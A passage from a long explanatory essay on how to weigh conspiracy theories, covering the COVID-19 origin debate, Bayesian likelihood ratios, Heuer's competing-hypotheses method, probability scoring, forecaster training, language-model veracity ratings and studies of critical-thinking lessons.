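This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The judges, Alexander and Filan all watched the same debate, and the superforecasters named it among ten sources they found especially interesting. Wilf conceded in closing that Miller probably knew more about the subject than anyone in the world. If a debater that skilled persuades a judge 90% of the time when right and 50% of the time when wrong, one vote has a likelihood ratio of only 1.8, and a second judge who always reacts like the first adds no further evidence.

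Alexander's test of the method would have a similar limit. Five people trained by Wilf might all learn to treat the market evidence as negligible and conclude that the virus leaked, even if it didn't. Their agreement would show that the method is consistent, which it must be to be useful, but not that its results are true. Disagreement is more informative, because Wilf's odds of 500 to 1 for a leak and Stansifer's of 1,300 to 1 against can't both be right about what the evidence supports.

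More analyses have not brought agreement. Michael Weissman, a physicist who favours a leak, published a Bayesian analysis of about 25,000 words. Alexander said he didn't have the energy to answer it, though Stansifer did. *What do I think of this Bayesian analysis* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, discusses another analysis by the economist Andrew Levin, who split the likelihood ratio into four parts. A colleague had asked the blogger whether a sensible person should be very convinced of a leak.

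### The scientific evidence in late 2026

The most thorough official review comes from a World Health Organization advisory group of 27 independent experts, who published their report in June 2025 after more than three years of work (WHO 2025). They concluded that the available evidence best supports an animal origin, either directly from bats or through another animal, but that the question remains open until they receive more data. They were still missing much of the information they needed to assess a lab leak. In *Nature*, 23 of the group's original members restated that most of the peer-reviewed evidence points to an animal (*COVID's origins*). The group gives no probability, and "best supported" could mean anything from a modest lead to near certainty.

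NPR's *Animal spillover?* (2026) describes virologists who study pandemic origins as much less divided than the American intelligence agencies. Studies in *Science* in 2022 found that the earliest known cases clustered around the market, and a 2024 study in *Cell* found genetic traces of the virus and of susceptible animals in the same part of the market. The evolutionary biologist Michael Worobey, who worked on these studies, estimated that if the virus had leaked, the chance of a coincidence at the market would be 1 in 10,000, the same figure as Miller's. Treating that figure as the probability of a leak would be the prosecutor's fallacy.

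Weissman (2026) disputes the market evidence in *An Article in Science on Wet-Market Covid Origins is Unreliable*, arguing that the virus reached people earlier and somewhere else. Weissman had earlier reasoned that if the outbreak began at the market, patients with no known link to it should live farther away than patients with one, because the virus would have passed through more people before reaching them. The patients with no known link lived closer, which could mean that doctors had searched too heavily for cases near the market. Alexander replied that vendors could have infected people in nearby restaurants, while customers might have come from across the city to buy unusual animals.

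### Intelligence assessments and political claims

American intelligence agencies have never agreed on the origin of COVID-19, and they reached no firm conclusion in 2021. The Department of Energy judged a laboratory leak more likely in 2023, as did the CIA in January 2025, both with low confidence. The CIA added that a leak and a natural origin both remained plausible. In intelligence reports, "low confidence" describes the quality of the information behind a judgement, so it can't be turned into a probability. An agency that thinks a leak 55% likely and one that thinks it 80% likely could both report low confidence.

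The Trump administration treats the matter as settled. In 2025, it replaced some official COVID-19 websites with The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025), whose full title refers to the "true origins" of the disease. On June 18, 2026, her last day as Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard released nearly 400 pages of documents. She accused Anthony Fauci, who led the US government's infectious disease institute until 2022, of suppressing evidence of a leak and lying to Congress. A press release in ODNI's *Press Releases 2026* (2026) describes research at the Wuhan laboratory as "now widely viewed as the source" of the pandemic. This is a political statement that most virologists reject.

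According to U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab's conditions were ripe*, analysts at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory concluded in May 2020 that the Wuhan laboratory had all the conditions necessary for an accidental release of a modified coronavirus. U.S. Right to Know is a campaign group that has long pressed for such records. A leak would have required these conditions, but they could also have existed without one. The finding has a likelihood ratio of 2 for someone who already thought there was an even chance of such conditions if no leak had occurred, and 1 for someone who took them for granted, as Wilf's side did in the debate.

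In July, Senator Rand Paul released more than 1,100 pages that Republican lawmakers say are Fauci's diary. Paul reads them as proof of a cover-up and points to an entry of February 1, 2020, after a call with leading scientists, that records "not total agreement" about the origin. In later entries quoted in NPR's *Rand Paul released Fauci's pandemic-era 'diary'* (2026), Fauci is almost certain of a natural origin but keeps an open mind about a leak, and writes that two possible explanations need not be equally probable. These entries would be surprising if Fauci had privately believed in a leak and hidden it. But they show only what he thought, and how much that tells us about the virus's origin depends on the evidence he had.

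At a Senate hearing on July 29, Fauci invoked his Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination more than 100 times, PBS News reported. His lawyers had already accused Paul of being fixated on having him prosecuted. A witness in that position would probably refuse to answer whether or not he had anything to hide, so the refusals are very weak evidence about where the virus came from.

Kamb (2026), in *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records*, reported on November 23 that a retired CIA officer disputes a claim by the intelligence director's office that it can't release more records. The officer says that intelligence reports on the origins remained readable after redaction. Such reports could show what American agencies knew and when, but the records that would change the odds most are in China. The WHO has asked for hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients,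 details of the animals sold at Wuhan's markets, and information about the work and safety conditions at the city's laboratories. China had not shared this material when the WHO's advisers published their report.

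## Checklists, evidence tables and tests of accuracy

The odds that the six people calculated from the COVID-19 evidence spanned 23 orders of magnitude, which is a reason to consider methods that don't require the arithmetic. Philosophers and sceptics have drawn up lists of warning signs. Intelligence agencies, which often have to decide whether someone is deceiving them, use tables of evidence and a fixed vocabulary for probability. These methods are easier than Bayes' rule, but they are worth using only if they lead to better answers, and testing that requires cases in which somebody knows the answer.

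### Lists of warning signs

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects 13 criteria for judging a conspiracy theory. Four come from the philosophy of science: a theory's internal faults, its success at making new predictions, its probability given the evidence, and its use of errant data. Three concern who benefits and how far to trust the individuals and institutions involved. Another four cover the size of the plot, whether the plotters would need superhuman abilities, what the theory assumes to exist, and whether it attributes to people's character what their circumstances explain. The last two concern a theory's usefulness and the consequences of believing it, rather than its truth.

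Lee Basham proposed the criterion of internal faults, which include contradictions, gaps, weak motives and failed predictions. Basham's example is the theory that Hitler was the Antichrist of the Book of Revelation. That theory fails because Hitler is dead and the kingdom of God has not come.

The encyclopedia offers the criteria as a toolbox, without weights, so two careful people can pick different ones and reach opposite verdicts. The criteria also overlap. A theory that needs 100,000 silent plotters fails on size, on the number of institutions we would have to distrust, and probably on superhuman abilities, but counting these as three separate faults would count one fact three times. Asking who benefits hardly helps to show that there was a plot, since somebody benefits from almost any official's death. It is more useful for choosing among suspects once other evidence points to a plot.

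Michael Shermer, the founder of *Skeptic* magazine, published a list of ten warning signs in *Scientific American* in 2010. They include a pattern made by connecting unrelated events, a need for nearly superhuman plotters, a large number of people who must keep silent, and a leap from small events to much larger ones. Shermer thinks that the more signs a theory shows, the less likely it is to be true.

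Counting the signs gives them equal weight, though one can be enough to reject a theory and five others may hardly matter. Some of Shermer's signs also describe the believers, such as their refusal to consider other explanations, and people can be stubborn about a true theory. The Watergate theory was true, yet in the summer of 1972 it showed some of the signs, since it linked scattered events and went from a small burglary to a White House conspiracy. A sign is evidence against a theory only if false theories show it more often than true ones, and checking that would require a large collection of theories already known to be true or false.

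### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, designed a more systematic method and described it in a chapter called *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*. Heuer thought that analysts usually pick the answer that seems likeliest and then look for support. They find plenty, without noticing that most of it fits other answers just as well. The technique has eight steps:

1. List the possible explanations, preferably in a group of people with different views.
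2. List the evidence and arguments, including assumptions and anything that ought to be there but isn't.
3. Make a table with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one piece of evidence at a time and mark whether it is consistent with each explanation.
4. Reword the explanations if necessary, and delete evidence that doesn't help to choose between them.
5. Go down each column and try to disprove the explanation. The one with the fewest marks against it is probably the likeliest.
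6. Check how far the result depends on a few items that could be wrong or faked.
7. Report how likely all the explanations are, not only the winner.
8. Name future events that would change the conclusion.

The table below applies the method to the official who fell down the stairs. The possible explanations are an accident, a murder plot, and a push from a panicked burglar. A plus means the evidence is consistent with the explanation, and a minus means it is inconsistent. The number after each sign is the probability of the evidence if that explanation is true. Heuer allows analysts to use these probabilities in place of the signs.

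| Evidence | Accident | Plot | Burglar |
|---|---|---|---|
| The official was working late | + (0.5) | + (0.5) | + (0.5) |
| The camera was off | − (0.05) | + (0.5) | − (0.05) |
| The diary is missing | − (0.05) | + (0.5) | − (0.2) |
| The guard saw nobody come in | + (0.9) | − (0.3) | − (0.3) |
| **Number of minuses** | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The first row fits every explanation equally well, so step 4 removes it. A plot then has the fewest minuses, so the method ranks it first. But if the prior probabilities are 98% for an accident and 1% each for a plot and a burglar, and the facts are independent, Bayes' rule gives 74% for an accident, 25% for a plot and 1% for a burglar.

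The two methods disagree because the table leaves out how common accidents are. Heuer does tell analysts to include their assumptions, so an analyst could add a row for "accidents are far more common than killings" and give the other two explanations a minus. A single minus produces a tie between an accident and a plot, but a double minus, which Heuer uses for very strong objections, puts the accident ahead. There is no rule for whether odds of 98 to 1 deserve one minus or two.

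Counting minuses also favors theories that fit any evidence. If the analyst adds a column for a plot with a perfect cover-up, that explanation earns no minuses, because such plotters would have kept out of the guard's sight too, and so it comes first however improbable it was to begin with. Heuer warns against rejecting deception merely because there is no sign of it, since a good deception leaves none. He keeps such "unproven" explanations on the list until something disproves them or a systematic search finds nothing. This is sensible advice about what to investigate, but an explanation that belongs on the list can still be very unlikely.

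*Applying Epistemology to Intelligence Analysis* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, criticizes the theory behind the method, arguing that Heuer blames failures on emotion and psychological bias and leaves out errors of logic.

### Testing the technique on analysts

American and British intelligence handbooks recommend Heuer's technique, though few people had tested it. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports an experiment with 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation, who had been in the job for 14 months on average. Half of them, chosen at random, spent half a day learning the technique and then had to use it. The others worked however they liked.

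The analysts had to work out which of four invented tribes a prisoner belonged to: Acanda (5% of the population), Bango (20%), Conda (30%) or Dengo (45%). They received 12 facts about the prisoner, such as the languages he spoke, and the percentage of each tribe that shared each trait. They could assume that all the facts were accurate. If the facts are independent, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 46% for Conda, 31% for Dengo, 15% for Bango and 8% for Acanda. By these figures, the facts alone fitted Acanda about as well as Conda, so the analysts needed the sizes of the tribes to choose between them.

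| What the analysts did | Trained (of 25) | Untrained (of 25) |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all 12 facts as relevant | 23 | 17 |
| Considered which facts best separated the tribes | 20 | 8 |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on assumptions | 15 | 1 |
| Used the sizes of the tribes | 3 | 13 |
| Chose the right tribe | 9 | 8 |

The training made analysts more thorough in some ways, but few of them used the base rates, which the technique does not mention. The training did not make them noticeably more accurate, though the experiment had too few people to rule out a real difference of 20 percentage points in either direction. The trained analysts also didn't follow the technique closely. Only five relied solely on the evidence against each tribe, as step 5 requires, and nine reached a final conclusion that did not match their own table.

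The analysts also gave a probability for each tribe. The four figures should have added up to 100%, but the average total was 154% in the untrained group and 177% in the trained group. The average error per tribe was 21 percentage points without the technique and 26 with it, while random guesses would have been off by 33. The differences between the groups could be due to chance. The trained analysts were much better at rating how useful each fact was, but there is no sign that the technique made their probabilities more accurate.

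Two simple corrections helped more. Adjusting each analyst's four figures as little as possible so that they added up to 100% cut the average error from 23 points to 15. Averaging the corrected figures of all 50 analysts cut it to 9, and averaging groups of three achieved most of this gain. Part of the gain is automatic, since averaging pulls even random answers towards the middle. But averaging the analysts' answers also improved the ranking of the tribes, which averaging random answers did not.

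Defenders of the technique could reply that real analysts never receive exact percentages. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) therefore used vaguer evidence. The study gave 227 Canadian graduates six invented criminal cases, with evidence in words such as "likely" and informants of varying reliability. Because the cases had no correct answers, it checked whether each person's probabilities were consistent with one another and with that person's own reading of the evidence. The technique gave no advantage. People with and without it revised their probabilities less than Bayes' rule required, and those using it tended to treat uninformative evidence as if it favoured one side.

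Earlier work that Karvetski and Mandel describe suggests that brief training in Bayesian reasoning works better. Intelligence analysts gave probabilities for two rival explanations in each of eight problems and then chose between them. The share who chose the explanation they had rated more probable in all eight problems rose from 53% before the training to 83% after it. The training taught them to draw trees of whole-number counts, similar to the earlier calculation that sorted 10,000 deaths into accidents and murders.

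### Words in place of numbers

Many analysts prefer words to numbers, but the same word can mean different things to different people. Sherman Kent, who led the CIA's Office of National Estimates, gives the standard example in *Words of Estimative Probability*. A 1951 estimate called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Kent had meant a chance of about 65%. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase, their figures ranged from 20% to 80%.

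American agencies now use the scale in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), which the office of the Director of National Intelligence issues.

| Words | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
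| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

The scale was designed for questions such as whether a country will attack its neighbour, and it suits conspiracy theories less well because it has no term for probabilities below 1%. An analyst who calls a faked moon landing "remote" puts it in the same band as a theory with a 4% chance, though most evidence is too weak to raise a probability from one in 100,000 to one in 25.

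Analysts may also state a confidence level, like the CIA's "low confidence" in a laboratory leak, but ODNI forbids them to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence. Someone who reads "we have low confidence that a plot is unlikely" can't tell whether the analyst suspects a plot or just has poor sources. According to the National Intelligence University, the flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes contained such language without explanation. Congress responded in 2004 by requiring checks on how analysts express uncertainty, and the 2007 standards required them to explain the basis for their confidence.

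### Scoring a probability

Once an answer is known, anyone can score the probabilities that people gave beforehand. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. If a person gives a claim the probability p, the score is

(p − o)²,

where o is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. Giving 0.9 to a false claim costs 0.81, and giving it 0.1 costs only 0.01. Giving 0.5 costs 0.25 whatever the answer.

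The score rewards honesty. If a person's real degree of belief is q but they report p, the score they should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only the first term depends on the report, and it is zero when p equals q. Someone who is 70% sure of a plot but claims certainty should expect a worse score, 0.30 rather than 0.21. The score therefore penalizes exaggeration, as a bet would.

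Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match outcomes. About 70% of the claims that a well-calibrated person rates at 70% turn out to be true. A person can be perfectly calibrated and still know very little. Suppose four people rate the same 100 conspiracy theories, ten of which are true.

| Person | Probabilities given | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Believes almost everything | 0.9 for every theory | 0.730 |
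| Rejects everything | 0 for every theory | 0.100 |
| Knows only the base rate | 0.1 for every theory | 0.090 |
| Can tell theories apart | 0.6 for ten theories, six of them true; 0.044 for the other 90, four of them true | 0.062 |

The last two people are both calibrated, but only the last can tell true theories from false ones. Rejecting every theory earns almost as good a Brier score as assigning each one the base rate, because most of the theories are false. Anyone who uses Brier scores to test how well people judge conspiracy theories therefore has to compare them with someone who rejects every theory, or use a list that includes many true ones.

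The Brier score also barely distinguishes between degrees of extreme confidence. If a theory turns out to be true, a person who gave it one chance in 1,000 scores 0.998, and a person who gave it one in a billion scores almost exactly 1. The logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, gives them penalties of 6.9 and 20.7.

Very low probabilities are hard to check. If a person gives 1% to each of 100 independent theories and none is true, this is good evidence that the true rate is below about 3%, since at a 3% rate there would be only about a 5% chance that none was true. Checking a rating of one in 1,000 to the same standard takes about 1,000 theories already known to be true or false.

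### Training forecasters

Forecasting tournaments can measure accuracy well because the answer to every question eventually becomes known. From 2011 to 2015, the US intelligence research agency IARPA funded tournaments on questions such as whether a leader would leave office by a certain date. Barbara Mellers and colleagues, who ran the Good Judgment Project's entry, randomly assigned volunteers to different conditions and reported in a 2014 paper that short training in probability and working in teams each improved accuracy. The training taught people to start from reference classes, average several estimates and watch for common biases.

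Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that in each of the four years, forecasters who had received less than an hour of training had Brier scores 6% to 11% better than untrained ones. The improvement is modest, since it would turn a score of 0.20 into about 0.18 or 0.19, but few other interventions have produced a lasting gain for so little effort.

Researchers could tell that the training worked only because the tournament questions were eventually answered. If Mellers and Chang had asked who planned Kennedy's assassination, they could have measured whether training changed people's estimates or brought them closer together, but not whether it made them more accurate. A good record on elections and wars is some reason to trust a forecaster's view of a disputed past event, but the skills may not carry over, because most of the tournament questions had many recent precedents and nobody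 was destroying the evidence.

Some of a theory's implications can still be turned into questions whose answers can be checked. Suppose a court orders a second post-mortem on the official. A person who suspects a plot puts the chance that it will find signs of a struggle at 60%, while a sceptic puts it at 5%. If it finds none, their Brier scores are 0.36 and 0.0025. That result would not settle whether there was a plot, but after a dozen such questions it would be clear whose view of the case predicts better.

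### Claims that may never be settled

Practising on old cases is one substitute when a theory produces no such questions. A tester could take the evidence available at the time, such as the Watergate file as it stood in September 1972, change the names, ask people for probabilities, and score their answers against what came out later. The tester would have to exclude anyone who recognised the case, so many famous cases would be unsuitable.

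Choosing cases for a test of accuracy is difficult because exposure proves a conspiracy real, but few events ever prove that there was none. A set of settled cases will therefore contain too many true theories. Suppose half the theories in the test are true and a person correctly learns to give 80% to those with a certain kind of evidence, which means the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 4. If only one theory in 100 is true outside the test, the same evidence justifies a probability of about 4%.

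Agreement between people working apart is another substitute. Scott Alexander proposed it as a test of Rootclaim's method, and agreement has the limit already described: people who share a teacher can share the teacher's mistakes. It also needs a correction for luck. Two people who each call nine theories in ten false, at random, will agree 82% of the time. Researchers usually correct for this with Cohen's kappa,

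κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by luck) / (1 − agreement expected by luck),

which is 0 for these two. If they agreed on 90% of the theories, kappa would be only 0.44.

Some evidence links consistency with accuracy. In the experiment by Dhami and colleagues, four of the five analysts who scored all their evidence by the same rule chose the right tribe, compared with nine of the 29 who did not. The numbers are tiny, and they concern how consistent each analyst was with themselves. Karvetski and Mandel cite forecasting research in which people with more coherent probabilities were more accurate. An incoherent or erratic method is therefore probably a poor one.

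### Rootclaim's record

Rootclaim says that new evidence consistently confirms its published conclusions, but it gives no examples on its About page. Astral Codex Ten mentions an early success in a famous Israeli murder case. Israeli courts had convicted Roman Zadorov of killing the schoolgirl Tair Rada in 2006. Rootclaim concluded that he was probably innocent and that someone else was the killer, and later DNA evidence seemed to support this. A retrial acquitted Zadorov in 2023. The acquittal is an independent check on whether he was innocent, though a court acquits whenever there is reasonable doubt. It does not show that Rootclaim identified the right culprit.

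Rootclaim's best-known other conclusion has fared worse. It holds that Syrian opposition forces fired the rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin that killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, in August 2013. The American, British and French governments and Human Rights Watch blamed the Syrian government. United Nations inspectors confirmed the use of sarin but had no mandate to say who was responsible. If the prevailing view is correct, Rootclaim made a serious error, but there is no agreed judge to settle the question.

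Two cases can't show whether a method is calibrated. A proper test would count every analysis Rootclaim has published, at the probability it gave at the time, and have somebody independent decide which questions later evidence has settled. If Rootclaim had given its favoured answer 86% in 20 independent cases, as it did for Putin's health, and all 20 had proved correct, that would suggest it was underconfident, perhaps because it allows so generously for error. Calibrated ratings would produce such a run only 5% of the time. The lost COVID-19 debate does not belong in this count, because the judges ruled on the arguments and nobody has established where the virus came from.

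### Scores from a language model

Researchers have begun to ask language models whether conspiracy theories are true, which is much cheaper than training human judges. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) did this in *Just the Facts*, a study of how conversations with AI change people's beliefs. Participants described a conspiracy theory they found convincing, and an AI model restated it in one sentence. Perplexity Sonar Pro, a language model that searches the web, then gave each statement a label and a veracity score from 0 to 100. The researchers told it to judge the central claim of a conspiracy, not the background facts.

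| Label | First experiment (1,290 people) | Second experiment (903 people) |
|---|---|---|
| False or mostly false | 70.2% | 73.4% |
| Mixed or partly true | 19.1% | 15.1% |
| Plausible or mostly true | 7.5% | 10.4% |
| Too vague to check | 3.1% | 1.1% |

Costello and colleagues used the labels for a secondary question, whether the AI argued differently against truer theories. They report no comparison with human judges when describing the ratings. They did compare the model with people on a different task, deciding whether an answer describes a conspiracy theory at all, and found good agreement.

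The 70% counts a theory once for each believer and covers only theories that somebody in the study found convincing, so it is not the base rate that generalists and particularists argue about. A veracity score may not be a probability either. A score of 40 could mean that a theory has a 40% chance of being true, or that it is certainly true in some parts and false in others. The Brier score applies only to the first meaning.

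*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) uses a similar scale for the individual claims in persuasive conversations, counting those that score below 40 as false. It also had five models rate whether social media posts supported a conspiracy theory. The models agreed with human coders on the direction 87% of the time, with a kappa of 0.62. This shows models can recognise what a post claims, which is much easier than knowing whether the claim is true.

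Comparing a model's veracity scores with fact-checkers' verdicts would be only a weak test. A model that searches the web has probably drawn on the fact-checkers' articles, so its agreement with them would not be independent confirmation. Expert judges would provide a better comparison if they worked without the model and rated theories that few people had written about. Researchers could also have the model rate each theory and its denial separately and check whether the two scores add up to 100, or reword a theory and check whether its score changes. A model that failed these checks would be unreliable, but one that passed could still be inaccurate.

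Accuracy can only be tested on theories whose answers are known, and old cases are even less suitable for testing models than for testing people. A model that has read about the Nixon tapes can't give an honest estimate of how likely the Watergate conspiracy was in September 1972. Changing the names may not hide a case from the model, so it would need training data that stopped before the answer came out. Researchers could instead store a model's scores for thousands of current theories and wait. Court cases, released archives or confessions will settle some of the theories within a few years, and researchers could then check whether about 20% of those scored at 20 turned out to be true. The theories that stay unsettled may be harder to judge than the rest, so a model that passed this test could still be wrong about them.

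## Courses and lessons in critical thinking

The training that improved forecasters' accuracy covered probability and bias in general. Psychologists and teachers have also tried to change how people judge conspiracy theories, using tasks that last a few minutes, single lessons and whole university courses. Most measured success by how far belief in conspiracy theories fell. This is a doubtful measure, because belief would also fall in people who started rejecting every such theory, including the true ones.

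### Short tasks and advance warnings

*The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories* (O'Mahony, Brassil and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 25 studies with 7,179 participants. The studies made 48 comparisons, usually between people who received some treatment and people who didn't. Belief changed in only 21 of those comparisons.

The review reports each effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary. Psychologists usually call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In the table, a negative figure means belief rose.

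| Treatment | What participants did | Effect on belief (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Priming | Did a short task meant to make them feel analytical, wary or in control | −0.13 to 0.56 |
| Inoculation | Read a refutation before they met the theory | −0.10 to 1.31 |
| Counterarguments | Read or heard objections to theories they already knew | 0.05 to 0.37 |
| Labelling | Saw a claim called a "conspiracy theory" rather than an "idea" | −0.10 to 0.07 |
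| University course | Studied science and pseudoscience for a semester | 1.07 |

O'Mahony and colleagues concluded that encouraging analytical thinking and teaching critical thinking work best. The evidence for the first, called analytical priming, is poor. All of it came from one paper with four studies, in which people unscrambled sentences or read text in a font that was hard to read. The font was supposed to make people think harder, and the researchers checked this with the Moses illusion. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, people often answer "two" without noticing that the Ark was Noah's. Other researchers later failed to find that a difficult font makes people any better at noticing.

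Većkalov, Gligorić and Petrović then repeated two of the four studies with more people in *No evidence that priming analytic thinking reduces belief in conspiracy theories*. According to FORRT's *Analytic thinking reduces belief in conspiracy theories*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, neither the scrambled sentences (302 people) nor the difficult fonts (488 people) increased analytic thinking or reduced belief in conspiracy theories.

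Inoculation, which means warning people about a conspiracy theory before they see propaganda for it, did better. In one experiment, some participants read a warning about the theory's factual errors and others read one about its faulty logic. The factual warning had an effect of 1.31 and the logical one 0.91, so a lesson in logic helped, but less than facts about the particular theory. Telling people beforehand that a message would try to change their beliefs removed much of the benefit.

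A larger analysis by the psychologist Lukasz Stasielowicz, *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs*, combined 56 samples with 27,996 participants and found an average effect size of only 0.16. If belief scores follow a bell curve, the average treated person has a lower score than about 56% of untreated people, compared with 50% if the interventions had no effect. Detecting such a small difference reliably takes about 600 people in each group, and many of the experiments were much smaller. Stasielowicz also rated 82% of the studies as at high risk of bias and found that few looked for long-term effects.

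### A semester of science and nonsense

Unlike the other treatments in O'Mahony and colleagues' review, the university course lasted about three months. Researchers measured beliefs that far apart in time only for this course. *Effect of Critical Thinking Education on Epistemically Unwarranted Beliefs in College Students* (Dyer and Hall, 2018) covers 806 students at a Californian state university. A critical thinking course called "Science and Nonsense" had 203 of the students, research methods had 225, and unrelated courses such as nutrition had 378.

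Each week in "Science and Nonsense", a group of students presented the best arguments for and against a claim. The others then wrote an assessment that identified fallacies, possible biases and trustworthy sources, and the instructor graded it. The topics began with ancient astronauts and Bigfoot, which few students care about deeply, and ended with harder ones such as homeopathy and climate change denial.

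In the first week and again in the last two weeks, students rated 37 unwarranted claims from 1 (totally sure it's false) to 5 (totally sure it's true). Those in "Science and Nonsense" believed an average of 10.7 claims at the start and 5.9 at the end. Beliefs did not change among students in the unrelated courses and barely changed among those in research methods. Learning how scientists design studies was therefore not enough to make students doubt these claims.

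The table shows the average ratings in "Science and Nonsense" by topic. The last column divides the fall in each average by the largest fall possible, since no rating could go below 1.

| Topic | Before | After | Fall | Share of possible fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health pseudoscience | 3.4 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 38% |
| UFOs, Bigfoot and similar | 2.5 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 53% |
| Paranormal powers | 2.3 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 54% |
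| Ghosts | 3.0 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 35% |
| Religious claims, such as faith healing | 3.0 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 30% |
| Conspiracy theories | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 30% |

Belief in conspiracy theories changed least, but it was low to begin with. The average student accepted fewer than one of the five theories, which included a faked moon landing and Holocaust denial. Relative to how far they could fall, beliefs in conspiracy theories fell about as much as religious beliefs. Students with better grades and test scores started with less belief in conspiracy theories and also changed less, as one would expect if many of them were already near the bottom of the scale.

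The effect of 1.07 in O'Mahony and colleagues' review overstates the change. The average rating fell by 0.3 and the standard deviation was 0.65, which gives a d of about 0.46. Dyer and Hall's figure matches a formula for comparing two separate groups, and this formula roughly doubles the effect when the same people answer twice. On the usual measure, a semester-long course changed beliefs in conspiracy theories no more than some of the brief treatments in the review did.

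Students chose their courses, so assignment was not random. Those who chose "Science and Nonsense" were already more sceptical and were more often men and science students. Dyer and Hall compared each student's answers with their earlier ones and controlled for these differences, but students who sign up for such a course may be more willing than others to change their minds. Only 144 of the 203 students answered both surveys. Nobody tested them after the semester ended, so the study can't show whether the effect lasted.

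The course seemed to teach something beyond its own examples. Students' ratings fell by an average of 0.81 points for claims their instructor had covered and by 0.49 for claims the instructor had not. The second drop could mean that students had become more critical in general, or just more inclined to disbelieve. The ratings don't distinguish these explanations, because all five conspiracy theories on the list were unfounded.

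### Single lessons

Caroti, Adam-Troian and Arciszewski (2022), in *Reducing teachers' unfounded beliefs through critical-thinking education*, tested a much shorter course on 130 French secondary-school teachers. All attended a single session on critical thinking, but only one group's session covered the difference between science and pseudoscience. A month later, that group scored lower on conspiracy mentality, the general tendency to suspect secret plots behind events (d = 0.60). Their belief in the supernatural fell more (d = 1.01).

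This is better evidence of a lasting effect than Dyer and Hall have, though a month is still short. The comparison group is also good, since both groups received a lesson in critical thinking. But again the assignment was not random, so the groups may have differed from the start in ways that affected their responses.

*The effectiveness of a scientific reasoning intervention for conspiracy theory beliefs* describes an experiment that randomly assigned 700 adults to a lesson on scientific reasoning or a control task. According to PsyPost's *A scientific reasoning intervention can reduce belief in conspiracy theories*, the control group listened to COVID-19 case figures. Everyone then judged seven passages. Four presented conspiracy theories, such as the claim that fluoride in water has lowered children's IQ. The other three were scientifically correct but did not describe real conspiracies.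 People who had taken the lesson found the conspiracy theories less credible than the control group did. Participants made these judgements soon after the lesson, so the experiment does not show whether the effect lasts.

A lesson's content seems to matter more than whether it makes people think hard. Biddlestone, Maertens and colleagues (2023), in *Teach a Person to Think*, encouraged actively open-minded thinking, which involves looking for evidence against one's own view. This made people better at telling true information from false and reduced their conspiracy beliefs. Biddlestone says in PsyPost's *A simple cognitive vaccine can make you more resistant to misinformation* that solving brainteasers did not reliably help and was sometimes linked to higher conspiracy beliefs.

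### Why a fall in belief can mislead

Suppose a person accepts 60% of the sound conspiracy theories they meet and 40% of the unsound ones. After a lesson, those rates fall to 40% and 20%. An experiment that asked only about unsound theories would show that the lesson had halved false belief. But the person now also rejects 60% of the sound theories, up from 40%.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed from work on radar operators in the Second World War, separates the ability to tell signals from noise from the readiness to report a signal. It assumes that each theory makes a stronger or weaker impression on a person, who accepts those above some threshold. Impressions of sound theories and unsound theories follow two overlapping bell curves of the same width. The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, measures how well the person discriminates:

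d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the proportion of sound theories that the person accepts, F is the proportion of unsound theories that the person accepts, and z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.6) is about 0.25 and z(0.2) is about −0.84. A d′ of 0 means that the person accepts sound and unsound theories equally often. The position of the threshold is

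c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2,

which is higher for a person who is more reluctant to accept any theory.

| | Sound theories accepted | Unsound theories accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lesson | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 0 |
| After a lesson that mainly makes people suspicious | 40% | 20% | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| After a lesson that improves discernment | 60% | 20% | 1.09 | 0.29 |

The suspicious person is hardly better than before at telling sound theories from unsound ones. A higher threshold for belief that cut acceptance of sound theories to 40% would, by itself, have cut acceptance of unsound ones to about 22%. The lesson cut it to 20%, only two percentage points lower. Both lessons in the table reduce false belief from 40% to 20%, so an experiment that tests only unsound theories would rate them equally.

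Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* describes how Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed studies of inoculation against fake news in 2023. The original reports had focused on the proportion of misinformation that people identified correctly. When Modirrousta-Galian and Higham also counted responses to true news, they found that the training had mostly made people more likely to call any news item false.

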